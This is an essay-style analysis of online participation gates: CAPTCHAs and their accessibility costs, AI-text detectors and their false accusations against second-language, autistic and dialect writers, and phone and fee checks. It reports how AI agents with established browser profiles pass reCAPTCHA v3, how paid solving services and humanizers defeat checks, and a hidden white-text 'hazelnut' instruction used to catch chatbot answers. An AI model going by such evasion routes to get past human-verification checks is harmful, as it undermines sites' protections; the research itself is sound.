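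Some people give up on CAPTCHAs. In the follow-up by Searles and colleagues, 174 of the 574 people who started left before the end, even though they were being paid. The puzzles were not the only reason, because many left before solving any. But *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024) found that people who failed on the first attempt often abandoned the page.

Unlike the figures above, *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) compares disabled people with others, though on a small scale, with 30 sighted volunteers and 20 who had impaired vision. On reCAPTCHA, the sighted group succeeded in 82.5% of attempts. The visually impaired group succeeded in 71% with their glasses on and 48% without them. Without glasses, they took 20 seconds on average, compared with 13 for the sighted group. The researchers were testing a rival product that uses a heat camera, so they had an interest in reCAPTCHA doing badly. The study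 also provides little evidence about people who are completely blind.

Most sites allow another try after a failed attempt, but retries help some people much more than others. Suppose a site allows three attempts, each with the same chance of success as in that study. About 0.5% of the sighted group would fail all three, compared with about 14% of the visually impaired group without glasses. The visually impaired group would be roughly 25 times as likely to be locked out, even though it is three times as likely to fail a single attempt.

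A blind person cannot solve a visual puzzle because a screen reader (software that reads a page aloud) has no text to read. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results*, based on 1,539 responses from the winter of 2023–24, ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic thing on the web "by a notable margin". The respondents were volunteers, so they may not represent all screen-reader users. About two-thirds of them rarely or never report barriers to a website's owner, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that a site is accessible.

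The problem affects more than discussion sites. *Accessibility of Digital Financial Applications for People With Visual Impairment*, a review of 23 studies, found that 14 reported trouble with visual CAPTCHAs.

The usual alternative is a recording of words or digits, to which designers add noise to confuse speech-recognition software. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021) describes an early test in which six blind participants completed only 46% of these tasks. A listener can't study a sound the way a viewer can study an image, and the screen reader may be talking over it. W3C also reports that reCAPTCHA v2 sometimes withheld the recording and told users that their computer or network might be sending automated queries, which left blind users with no puzzle they could try.

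Deaf people can't use audio CAPTCHAs, and deafblind people can use neither the audio nor the visual version. Dyslexia makes distorted letters harder to read, and dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers, can make even simple sums a barrier. Sliding a jigsaw piece into place requires fine motor control (accessibilite.public.lu, *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility*, 2025).

Language excludes people too. Distorted Latin letters are harder for people who grew up reading Arabic or Thai, and their keyboards may not have Latin letters. Audio CAPTCHAs in languages other than English were very rare when W3C wrote its note. Image grids require less reading, but visitors must know what a taxi or a fire hydrant looks like in the country pictured.

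### Who gets a low score

W3C welcomed invisible scoring because it should make things much easier for disabled people, since someone with a good score has nothing to see, hear or solve. But the score depends on how closely a visit resembles other visits, and disabled people often use computers differently. W3C found widespread reports that people who navigate by keyboard, as many screen-reader users do, were failing the v2 checkbox and being sent to the old puzzles. Communications of the ACM reports that many verification systems make no allowance for slow responses or neurodivergent behaviour.

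Blocking cookies or browsing in private mode can also lower the score, because it removes the history that the service uses to recognise an ordinary visitor. The computer scientist Mauro Migliardi told Communications of the ACM that people who wipe this history to protect their privacy end up resembling machines.

Network addresses cause a similar problem. Virtual private networks (VPNs) and Tor, a free network that hides its users' locations, send many people's traffic through the same few addresses. Mobile carriers, universities and libraries also often give many users the same address. If one person sends spam from a shared address, everyone else using it may look suspicious.

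An experiment by Ousat and colleagues suggests how much a visitor's history can matter. They had four AI agents, programs that operate a browser by themselves, log in to a test site protected by reCAPTCHA v3, and they changed only the browser. The agents scored 0.1 and never got in when they used Chrome in private mode or with a newly created Google account. With an established account and its browsing history, the same agents scored between 0.7 and 1.0 and got in on at least 18 of 20 trials.

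The team tested only programs, so a person in private mode might well score higher than 0.1. But a long record as a Google user was enough for the service to accept these programs as human, so such a record is a poor proxy for being a person. Someone with a new phone, a library computer or a dislike of Google has much less of a record. The effect is a little like that of the Southern rule requiring a registered voter to vouch for each applicant, because both favour people with existing ties to the system.

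### What accessibility rules require

The main web accessibility standard is W3C's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which many laws refer to. It normally requires a text description for every meaningful image, but it exempts CAPTCHAs because a description would give away the answer. The site must instead label the image as a CAPTCHA and offer a version that uses a different sense. A picture with an audio alternative satisfies this rule, although a deafblind person can use neither.

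A newer rule covers logging in. W3C's *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)* explains that a site may not make people remember, transcribe or solve something to log in unless it offers another way or some help, such as letting a password manager fill in the field. Transcribing a recording does not count as another way.

The rule has two large gaps. It allows tests that ask people to recognise objects, such as "select all images with cars", although W3C advises against them. It also covers only people who already have an account, but sites often use CAPTCHAs to screen people trying to open one. W3C accepts that pictures that make sense only in one culture are a problem, but does not treat this as an accessibility issue.

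In the United States, state and local governments will have to meet an older version of the guidelines, WCAG 2.1, which does not contain the login rule. A city that puts a CAPTCHA on its online consultation could therefore comply fully and still keep some residents out. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved the compliance deadline for governments serving 50,000 people or more from April 2026 to April 2027. Smaller ones have until April 2028, according to *DOJ Extends WCAG 2.1 AA Compliance Deadlines for Local Governments*, a notice from CTAS, a University of Tennessee advisory service.

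### How well the tests stop machines

Spammers have paid for CAPTCHA answers for almost two decades. Low-wage workers typed them in at first, and software now produces many of them. In 2026, Ousat and colleagues bought answers from seven services and submitted them to real gates on their own test sites, with 100 trials for each service and gate.

| Gate | Services offering it | Trials passed | Median time |
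|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 7 of 7 | 100% | 49–53 seconds |
| Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% | 14–17 seconds |
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100% | 55 seconds |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% | 93 seconds |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63% | 18 seconds |

Solving services charged $0.10 to $5.00 per 1,000 answers. For reCAPTCHA v2, the most common puzzle-based gate, the false acceptance rate for anyone willing to pay was therefore 100%. People in the 2023 study solved its image puzzles correctly 81% of the time. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the services had up to four minutes per answer, but the puzzle seems to offer little, if any, protection against an attacker who pays.

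reCAPTCHA v3 held up much better against the services, which passed 23% of the time on average. It did not hold up against AI agents that had an established browser profile. In a further test, Ousat and colleagues ran two agents with four language models, making 100 attempts with each combination. Between 55% and 99% of the attempts ended in a completed login, and every completed login scored at least 0.9. The failures happened because the agent did not finish filling in the form. One of the best results came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and by now rather old model, so passing this gate does not seem to require much intelligence.

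Solving puzzles is harder for language models without outside help. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) built ten kinds of CAPTCHA in a simulator and had eight models try to solve them by clicking, dragging and typing. They then added clutter to the page, made five kinds of puzzle harder, and for eight kinds checked whether the model's actions were consistent with really solving the puzzle. The table gives the average success rates of the five strongest models.

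| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok-4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 26% | 6% | 5% |

The other three models stayed below 21% throughout. Checking the actions made the biggest difference for the strongest model, which had solved 88% of the same eight kinds of puzzle when only the answer counted. This is the best evidence that a CAPTCHA can still stop a capable model, though probably not for long, since the leading companies have already released stronger ones. An attacker can also pay a solving service instead. A rule that requires natural-looking mouse drags may well block people who control the pointer with their head or use only a keyboard.

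### AI answers in online surveys

Researchers who run online surveys have a strong reason to keep AI out, because they are paying for human answers. In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025) describe one of their own studies, which recruited participants through Prolific, a company that checks its members' identity documents and advertises those members as "100% human". In a pilot, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, and some of the answers had plainly come from a chatbot.

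For the main study, the team added several checks:

| Check | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Two reCAPTCHA v2 tests | 0.2% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 score below 0.7 | 2.7% |
| Hidden instruction, in white text, to mention "hazelnut" | 1.6% |
| Attempt to copy or paste, which the survey now blocked | 4.7% |

These low figures could mean that the checks had deterred most AI use or that they were missing it. Rilla and colleagues concluded that the checks were not enough, because several participants who had passed all of them gave identical nonsensical answers. The checks also gave conflicting results. Only two of the sixteen people who mentioned hazelnuts had a low reCAPTCHA score.

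The disagreement makes sense if most of the sixteen were real people using a chatbot. A CAPTCHA tests whether a person is present, so they could tick the box themselves and then have a language model answer the questions. Some AI agents are designed to pause at a CAPTCHA so that their owner can solve it.

The checks could also have caught innocent people. Someone working in a second language might reasonably copy a question into a translation program. A screen reader will normally read out white text hidden on a white page, so a blind participant could have followed the hidden instruction in good faith. The team's cut-off of 0.7, chosen after the pilot, was also stricter than Google's suggested 0.5.

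### Do layers of checks raise attackers' costs?

Rilla and colleagues don't expect any single check to work. They argue for using several together to make cheating more expensive and less practical, even if some of it continues. The best case for keeping CAPTCHAs is therefore that they can be worth having even if a determined attacker can get past them.

In 2017, the broadband industry's campaign submitted 8.5 million fake comments on net neutrality. At $3 per 1,000, solving a CAPTCHA for each one would have cost about $25,500, adding 0.6% to the $4.2 million the campaign spent. The 19-year-old who also sent 7.7 million comments would have had to pay about $23,000, which might well have stopped them. CAPTCHAs therefore seem to be a reasonable defence against pranksters and hobbyists, but a very weak one against organisations with a budget.

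Attackers pay for services that solve CAPTCHAs. Ousat and colleagues cite research by the security company Kasada on 22 groups that break into accounts using stolen passwords. About 65% of the attacks used solving services and rented home internet addresses, and 85% of the targeted organisations already had some form of bot detection.

Another layer is more likely to help if attackers have to pay to get past it every time. Solving services charge for each answer, but an attacker needs to get an established browser profile only once, and Ousat and colleagues found that reusing it added no measurable cost to later attempts. However, they made only 100 attempts with each combination, and Google might notice a profile that posted a million comments. They recommend tying trust to a particular device through device attestation, a manufacturer's signed statement that the device is genuine. This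 would make trust harder to copy, but it would also make entry depend on owning the right device.

Each added check also takes up real people's time and blocks some of them. Suppose a visitor to a site must pass four checks, and failing one does not make failing another more likely. If most people have a 1% chance of failing each check, about 4% of them will fail at least one. If people who use a screen reader have a 15% chance, about 48% of them will.

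A site could instead act only when two checks agree. This would protect people whom a single check misjudges, but it would also miss a lot of AI-generated content. In the survey by Rilla and colleagues, a rule requiring both the hidden word and a low reCAPTCHA score would have flagged only two of the sixteen people who mentioned hazelnuts.

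## Detectors that judge whether a text was written by AI

AI-text detectors are the only participation gates that test the content itself. In a 2023 study, early detectors flagged as machine-written most of the English learners' essays it tested. The best commercial detectors now rarely flag text written without AI. But they often flag text that a person wrote and then asked a chatbot to tidy, and they usually miss fully machine-written text that has been run through software to disguise it.

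### How the detectors work

Many detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. The detector runs the text through such a model and looks up the probability of each token the writer actually used. For a text of *N* tokens, it then computes the average surprise:

*H* = −(1/*N*) × Σ log P(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

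Detectors usually measure perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. A perplexity of 12 means roughly that predicting each token was as uncertain as picking among 12 equally likely ones. Language models tend to choose likely words, so detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Some also measure burstiness, which is how much the predictability varies within the text. The commercial detector GPTZero uses both, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tested it.

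People can write predictably too. Someone with a limited vocabulary will reuse common words, which lowers the perplexity. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, measured an average *H* of 2.5 (a perplexity of about 12) for a set of English learners' essays and 2.99 (about 20) for essays by American schoolchildren.

Other detectors are classifiers that developers train on a large number of texts labeled as human or AI. Pangram, a commercial detector, works this way and does not use perplexity. Its developers repeatedly retrain it on human texts that are hard for it to classify.

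Researchers disagree about whether training a detector keeps it from mistaking predictable human writing for AI text. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) found that trained classifiers still rely mostly on how typical a text is. Al Ali and colleagues, who worked mainly with Czech text, found only a weak correlation between predictability and the scores of the detectors they tested. Both findings could be correct, since the two studies tested different detectors in different languages.

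A watermark needs the cooperation of the company that runs the model. As the model writes, it slightly favours certain words according to a secret key, and anyone with the key can check whether those words appear more often than by chance. A person writing unaided would hardly ever produce the pattern, whatever their first language. But people can avoid the watermark by using a model that has none, and it could also appear in a text that the model only translated. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, report that OpenAI has held back new detection tools, saying it is wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing.

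### Thresholds and false accusations

Most detectors compute a score for a text and flag it if the score is above a cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowers the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, but lets more AI text through. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, deliberately lets more AI text through to keep false positives low. Its vice-president of AI said in a statement carried by Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* that the company tests to keep false positives under 1% and does not report AI writing below 20%.

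*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) suggests that an organisation first decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, then compare detectors at that rate. When the rate was capped at 0.5%, only Pangram kept its accuracy. Open-source detectors wrongly flagged up to 78% of human text as AI-generated, according to a University of Chicago summary of the study (BFI, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, 2025).

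Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026 on 495 pre-ChatGPT passages by well-known writers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages as AI-written. Originality.ai flagged 4%, including 10% of the fiction.

Even a low false positive rate can produce many false accusations if most posts are human-written. Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts, 10% of them AI-written, and uses a detector that catches 90% of the AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human-written ones. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 AI-written posts and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones, so one in eleven flagged posts was written without AI.

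Now suppose the false positive rate is 10% for one group, perhaps people writing in a second language. They write a tenth of the posts and use AI as often as everyone else.

| | Everyone else | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Human-written posts | 8,100 | 900 |
| AI-written posts flagged | 810 | 90 |
| Human-written posts flagged | 81 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 9% | 50% |

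Half of the flags on this group's posts are wrong. The group writes only a tenth of the human posts but receives more than half of the false accusations. The overall false positive rate is still just 1.9%.

People easily confuse the false positive rate with the chance that a flag is wrong. In *Scanning for Pangram errors*, veryfineprint writes as the organiser of a small romance book community that turned to Pangram because of the many unlabelled AI works it was seeing. veryfineprint takes Pangram's advertised rate of 1 in 10,000 to mean that a flagged text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being human-written. In the forum above, that chance would be about 1 in 1,000, which is still very low. But if only one post in 1,000 were AI-written, about one flag in ten would be wrong.

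### People writing in a second language

The best-known evidence of bias is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from old detectors. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays (TOEFL is a test of English for non-native speakers) from a Chinese education forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Eighteen of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one.

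Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT rewrite the TOEFL essays with words a native speaker might choose, and the average false positive rate fell to 12%. A learner could therefore avoid being flagged by having ChatGPT edit their essay. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the rate rose from 5% to 57%. This increase is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had in fact edited those essays. The samples were also small, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as language.

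Al Ali and colleagues gave the same essays to Plagramme, a newer commercial detector. It flagged 23% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones, so the gap had narrowed a lot but not closed. They found no systematic bias in Czech, where Plagramme flagged 2% of essays by non-native speakers and 1% of essays by native schoolchildren. Learners of Czech make many grammatical mistakes, which makes their writing less predictable to a language model than that of native speakers.

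*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) found that, among applicants to an American master's programme in public policy, international applicants and people who had taken an English test were no more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The researchers ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays from before ChatGPT, so almost any flag was a mistake. GPTZero wrongly flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram did so for 0.3%. With so few errors, the study could have missed a modest gap between the groups, though not one as large as the one found in 2023. These applicants are also probably better at English than many learners who post on forums.

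*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Stowe and colleagues in which sixteen detectors labelled learners' essays as AI-written more often than other essays. It also argues that the conditions in which a group usually writes may explain part of such gaps. For instance, an exam essay with a prescribed structure might look AI-written regardless of who wrote it.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested thirteen publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. Their false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Professional editing lowered one detector's rate from 17% to 8% and raised another's from 25% to 32%. The study had no native writers for comparison, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

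A forum that pays for Pangram or GPTZero will probably flag few learners who write unaided, while one that downloads an open-source detector might flag nearly all of them. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, an overview from the British higher education think tank HEPI, similarly concludes that no single accuracy figure applies to all detectors.

### Autistic writers and dialect speakers

Some autistic students and academics say they were falsely accused of using AI and suspect that their formal or formulaic style was the reason. To test this, Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from similar general forums. When they excluded posts shorter than 300 words and cut the rest to exactly that length, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%.

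The difference is statistically significant but small. Posting in an autism forum is only a rough sign that someone is autistic, and AI may have written some of the posts. The detector is also long out of date, so the result may not apply to how current commercial detectors classify autistic people's writing.

Dialect made a bigger difference in *BAID* (2025), a study by Basu, Zhang and Raheja, who work for the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly. *BAID* tested four open-source detectors on human writing, including short posts in three kinds of English. The table gives the share of human posts that each detector wrongly flagged.

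| Detector | Standard American | African American Vernacular | Singaporean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desklib | 65% | 80% | 74% |
| E5-small | 3% | 29% | 65% |
| Radar | 28% | 48% | 75% |
| ZipPy | 1% | 2% | 2% |

ZipPy has almost no gap only because it passed nearly everything, including the AI-written posts. The other three detectors all did worse on African American and Singaporean English. Short posts give any detector little text to analyze, and these rates are so high that no sensible forum would use Desklib on such posts.

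Basu and colleagues also compared detectors' errors on essays by students with and without a disability. E5-small wrongly flagged 81% of essays by disabled students and 63% of those by other students, while ZipPy made more mistakes on essays by students without a disability.

### Edited and disguised text

A verdict of "human" or "AI" doesn't fit a text that is partly both. *MixDetect* (2026) notes that conventional detectors cannot measure how much of a text AI has edited, although some newer ones add a "mixed" category or a score. Measuring this may be difficult for any detector. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found no single style that marks AI-edited text, although certain words are much more common in it than in human writing ("notably" appears 27 times as often).

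Good detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with Pangram on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors disagreed on 118 of the 1,000 articles, and in 108 of those cases GPTZero labelled the article human and Pangram labelled it AI-written.

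Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, compared how AI detectors treat honest editing and deliberate disguise. They took abstracts of academic articles and had a language model either improve the wording or write a new abstract from the article. Then they ran the results through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. The table shows how often the detectors flagged abstracts from 2013–15, whose originals were certainly written by humans.

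| Version of the abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original with AI-improved wording | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract by AI | 97% | 84% |
| AI versions after the humanizer | 1.5% | 4% |

An author who wrote an abstract and asked AI to improve the prose was far more likely to be flagged than someone who had AI write it and then disguised it with a humanizer. The study somewhat overstates the danger of light editing, because it told the model to rewrite the text with at least some changes, not just to correct grammar. Karr and colleagues also did not check whether the humanizer preserved the meaning.

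People can disguise AI-generated text without special software. Epoch AI showed language models five passages by an author and asked for a new one in the same style. The three detectors it tested caught almost all the text generated from a simple request, but they missed 10% to 18% of the imitations overall and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

The evidence conflicts on whether polishing text with AI is more likely to get non-native English writers flagged than native ones. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, Pratama (2025) tested 72 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and GPTZero classified every original as human. After two language models improved the abstracts' readability, GPTZero labelled 25% of the polished versions by non-native authors as entirely AI-written, compared with 11% of those by native authors. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025), in *Response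 to "ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection"*, report that detectors flagged 75% to 85% of polished letters to a dermatology journal regardless of the authors' language background. However, that study treated authors at US institutions as native speakers, and Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, point out that many of them grew up speaking another language.

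### When help with writing breaks the rules

Even a detector that never made a mistake would leave a second equity problem, because a ban on AI-generated text burdens people who rely on AI to help them write much more than fluent writers who type easily. Someone who writes a comment in Vietnamese and has a chatbot translate it into English breaks the rule, even though every idea in the comment is their own. So does a person who can't type and asks a language model to turn a rambling dictation into paragraphs, or someone with dyslexia who has it correct a draft.

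The master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied prohibited AI and required applicants to sign a statement that they had not used it. In 2025, GPTZero nevertheless flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, or 56% overall. If the programme had used the detector as a gate, it would have refused more than half of the real people who applied. GPTZero's false positive rate of 0.8% does not reflect the scale of this exclusion because it counts only human writing wrongly flagged as AI.

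Many of these applicants may deserve little sympathy, since they broke a rule they had agreed to and the flagged essays were mostly AI-written. But GPTZero's "AI written" category also includes human drafts that AI has rewritten, so the flag doesn't show whether an applicant had their own ideas and needed help expressing them.

Pratama proposes that journals assume AI has helped with the language of every manuscript unless the author says otherwise, and hold authors responsible for the content. Authors would still have to disclose any passages that AI generated from scratch.

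### Who decides, and on what evidence

Editors who support bans reply that they have to read all of this material. Anyone can generate an article in a minute, but a volunteer may need an hour to check its claims and sources. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about language models were multiplying and "editors were being overwhelmed". Applying a rule about wording is much quicker than working out whose ideas a text contains. This argument deserves weight because if the volunteers give up, honest contributors lose the site too. It is weaker where something else, such as a cap on submissions, would control the volume.

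After a discussion among more than 40 editors, the English Wikipedia banned language models from generating or rewriting article content in March 2026, but still allows some AI assistance. The previous guideline covered only new articles that AI wrote from scratch, according to Adair (2026) in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Under the new policy, quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), editors may accept a language model's basic copyedits to their own writing, "provided the LLM does not introduce content of its own". They may also use AI to translate articles from other Wikipedias if they know the original language well enough to check the result.

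Volunteers enforce Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated articles, mainly by reading. Some may be very good at it. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* describes a 2025 study in which five people who used language models every day made one mistake in judging 300 non-fiction articles. But techyes' *Wikipedia ai generated article ban* (2026) reports that the policy warns that some people may naturally write like language models. An editor under suspicion can at least point to the public record of their edits, and a blocked editor can ask another administrator to review the block.

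The German Wikipedia went further in February 2026, when its members voted 208 to 108 to prohibit text that language models have created or edited, with some exceptions for translation and research, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content while other language editions take a softer approach* (2026). The ban also applies to discussion pages, where people argue about what articles should contain, and administrators can permanently block repeat offenders. A contributor with shaky German who has a chatbot correct their comments could therefore be excluded from those discussions.

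An accusation based on a detector is particularly hard to answer. Plagiarism software can point to the copied source, but, as Chambers and Kelley note, an AI-text detector gives only a verdict and a score. Drafts and edit histories are better evidence, but people who don't expect an accusation may not keep them.

A master's programme banned AI but had no procedure for enforcing the ban. It did not run essays through a detector or investigate anyone. In an experiment by Isley and colleagues, five of its admissions staff judged up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written. About a third of the essays that the staff suspected of being AI-written were written by humans, according to GPTZero. The staff also gave lower marks to essays they believed were AI-written, even after the researchers accounted for quality.

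Such suspicions seem to have hurt real applicants. Each AI-written essay lowered the chance of admission by an estimated 1.5 percentage points, after adjustment for hundreds of other characteristics, though unmeasured differences between applicants could explain part of this. A reader who marks down an essay because it sounds like a machine has much the same discretion as a voting registrar judging an answer about the constitution, but doesn't share the registrar's aim of excluding a group. The programme never formally accused anyone of using AI, so applicants who had written every word themselves had no decision about AI use to appeal.

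## Accounts, fees, phone numbers and devices as entry conditions

Some sites require something that is hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription, a phone number or a recent phone. Most people need only one, whereas someone who wants a thousand fake accounts needs a thousand. The approach works if the expense deters people from making fake accounts before it shuts out real users. Phone checks now fail this test because they are cheap to bypass, and a fee high enough to deter spammers may be more than many people can afford.

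### When a fee deters fake accounts

*PACT*, a technical paper from Firefox maker Mozilla, explains that bots do much of their harm through volume, so a site may only need to limit how much each visitor can do. But this is useless if an attacker can create new identities for free, so the site has to tie the limit to something scarce.

Money is the simplest example. Suppose a fake account earns its operator an amount *v* before the site removes it and costs *c* to set up and run. A fee *f* deters the operator only if:

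*f* > *v* − *c*

The fee excludes a person if it is higher than *w*, the most that person can or will pay. To keep out fake accounts without excluding many people, a fee must be above *v* − *c* but no higher than nearly everyone's *w*. If *w* is below *v* − *c* for many people, no single fee can do both.

In 2023, X (formerly Twitter) tested a $1 annual charge for new accounts. It now sells its Premium subscription for $8 a month in the United States, and subscribers in many poorer countries, including Malawi, Niger and Uganda, pay the same price.

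The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, introduced an index of what sellers charge to verify a fake account, which averaged 10 cents on X. It also cites a 2022 study in which about $10 bought 200 fake comments, or 5 cents each. The table uses average yearly incomes per person of roughly $80,000 in the United States and $600 in Malawi.

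| | $1 a year | $8 a month |
|---|---|---|
| First payment for 1,000 fake accounts | $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Comments each account must sell to recover it | 20 | 160 |
| Yearly cost as a share of US income | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Yearly cost as a share of Malawian income | 0.2% | 16% |

A fee works better when a site removes fake accounts quickly, because the operator then has to pay again. A fake account might sell 20 comments in an afternoon, so the $1 fee would deter few spammers unless X removed their accounts within hours. The $8 fee would be a much bigger obstacle, but it would cost an average Malawian about a sixth of their income.

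Charging less in poorer countries would help real people there, and X sets local prices in some countries. But someone running fake accounts can register them wherever they are cheapest and use them elsewhere, so the lowest local price may become the price of a fake account everywhere.

Some operators are not trying to earn money from each account. The broadband industry spent about 50 cents per fake comment in its campaign against net neutrality. A $1 charge per comment would have roughly tripled that cost. A trade association might still have paid, but the charge would probably have kept many ordinary people from commenting.

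### Phone numbers

Sites verify a phone number by texting it a code for the user to type in. Sellers get around this by using "farms" of thousands of SIM cards and virtual numbers to receive codes for their customers. In the year to July 2025, the average price of a verification was $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the United States, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. "The costs are absolutely trivial," Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge research, said in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025).

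The real cost of a verification is somewhat higher because some purchases fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one big provider's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If buyers had to pay for failures, 26-cent codes with a 21% success rate would cost about $1.24 per successful verification. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology* gives a typical price of around 50 cents. It also weights averages by the number of verifications on sale, so large stocks of cheap ones pull an average down.

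The sellers can keep prices low partly because one SIM card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms, even if each platform limits how many accounts a phone number can verify.

Roozenbeek's team argues that regulating SIM cards could discourage manipulation, and attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules. But under such rules, someone without an accepted document can't get a number, and so can't join any site that requires one. Strict rules in one country also do little for a platform that accepts numbers from anywhere. Before national elections, prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Both apps let other users see which country a number comes from. The team found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram.

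The index measures the price of fake accounts, so it doesn't show how many real people phone checks exclude. Some people have no phone, and others lose their number when they can't afford to top up. A family that shares a phone gets only one account if the site allows one per number. Someone hiding from a violent former partner or a hostile government may have a number but be afraid to hand it over.

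Many platforms also block virtual numbers because sellers of throwaway verifications use them. This can shut out people who rely on an internet calling service. These people could buy a throwaway verification, but they would not control the number and might lose the account if the platform checked the number again.

### Paid posting and paid badges

In 2023, X ran a test called "Not A Bot" that charged new, unverified accounts in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post or interact with posts. X said the charge was "not a profit driver" (Fortune, 2023).

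X's paid badge works differently, because people can post without it. Twitter used to give free blue checkmarks to accounts it considered notable or of public interest, once they had confirmed their identity. Data & Society's *A Working History of the Verified Internet* recounts how Elon Musk started selling them for $7.99 a month in November 2022, just after he bought the company. Buyers could change their display names, and accounts with new checkmarks were soon impersonating Eli Lilly, Nintendo and Tesla, so the checkmark came to be associated with trolls rather than status.

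The impersonators had paid the fee, but payment did not verify their names. X now reviews a profile before granting the checkmark and removes it after a name change until it has reviewed the account again. Subscribers must also confirm a phone number, so paying the fee is not enough to get a checkmark.

The subscription also buys reach. X prioritizes replies from paying users, with larger boosts at $8 and $40 a month than at $3. Users can also limit replies to verified accounts, which makes payment a condition of joining that conversation. Someone who can't pay may still be able to post, but fewer people are likely to see it. A false rejection rate would not include this loss, because the site has not rejected anyone.

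Paying can also increase what a fake account earns. X Premium subscribers can apply for payments based on how often other Premium users see their posts. In July 2026, X removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically, and Search Engine Journal reports that money was the motive. If a subscription earns more than it costs, raising the price and the rewards together won't deter people who run fake accounts.

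### Is paid posting a poll tax?

Like a Southern poll tax, X's charge was $1 a year and exempted people who already had access. But after a century of inflation, X's charge was far smaller in real terms. X Premium, which is not required for posting, costs $84 for a year paid upfront, more than a typical poll tax of $30 to $60 in 2022 dollars.

To pay a fee, a person needs a bank card or another accepted way to pay online, and the payment may reveal their name to the company. Even a $1 fee can therefore exclude a teenager or someone without a bank account, and it can deter a person who posts anonymously for safety.

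As with other gates, the comparison is weak for a private site with competitors and much stronger for a regulator that charges people to comment.

Instead of charging a fee, a site could ask for a small deposit and refund it later, so that the cost depends on how an account behaves. Suppose a site asks for $10 and keeps the deposits of 80% of fake accounts and, by mistake, 1% of real people. The average fake account loses $8, while the average real person loses 10 cents. A deposit can therefore deter operators who earn more per account than many people could afford to pay in fees.

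People still need $10 to spare for the deposit and a way to pay it. The site also has to tell fake accounts from real ones eventually, which is the problem it was trying to avoid. Real users whom it often mistakes for fake ones will lose the most deposits. If the site keeps the forfeited money, it has a financial reason to be strict about which accounts it accepts as real.

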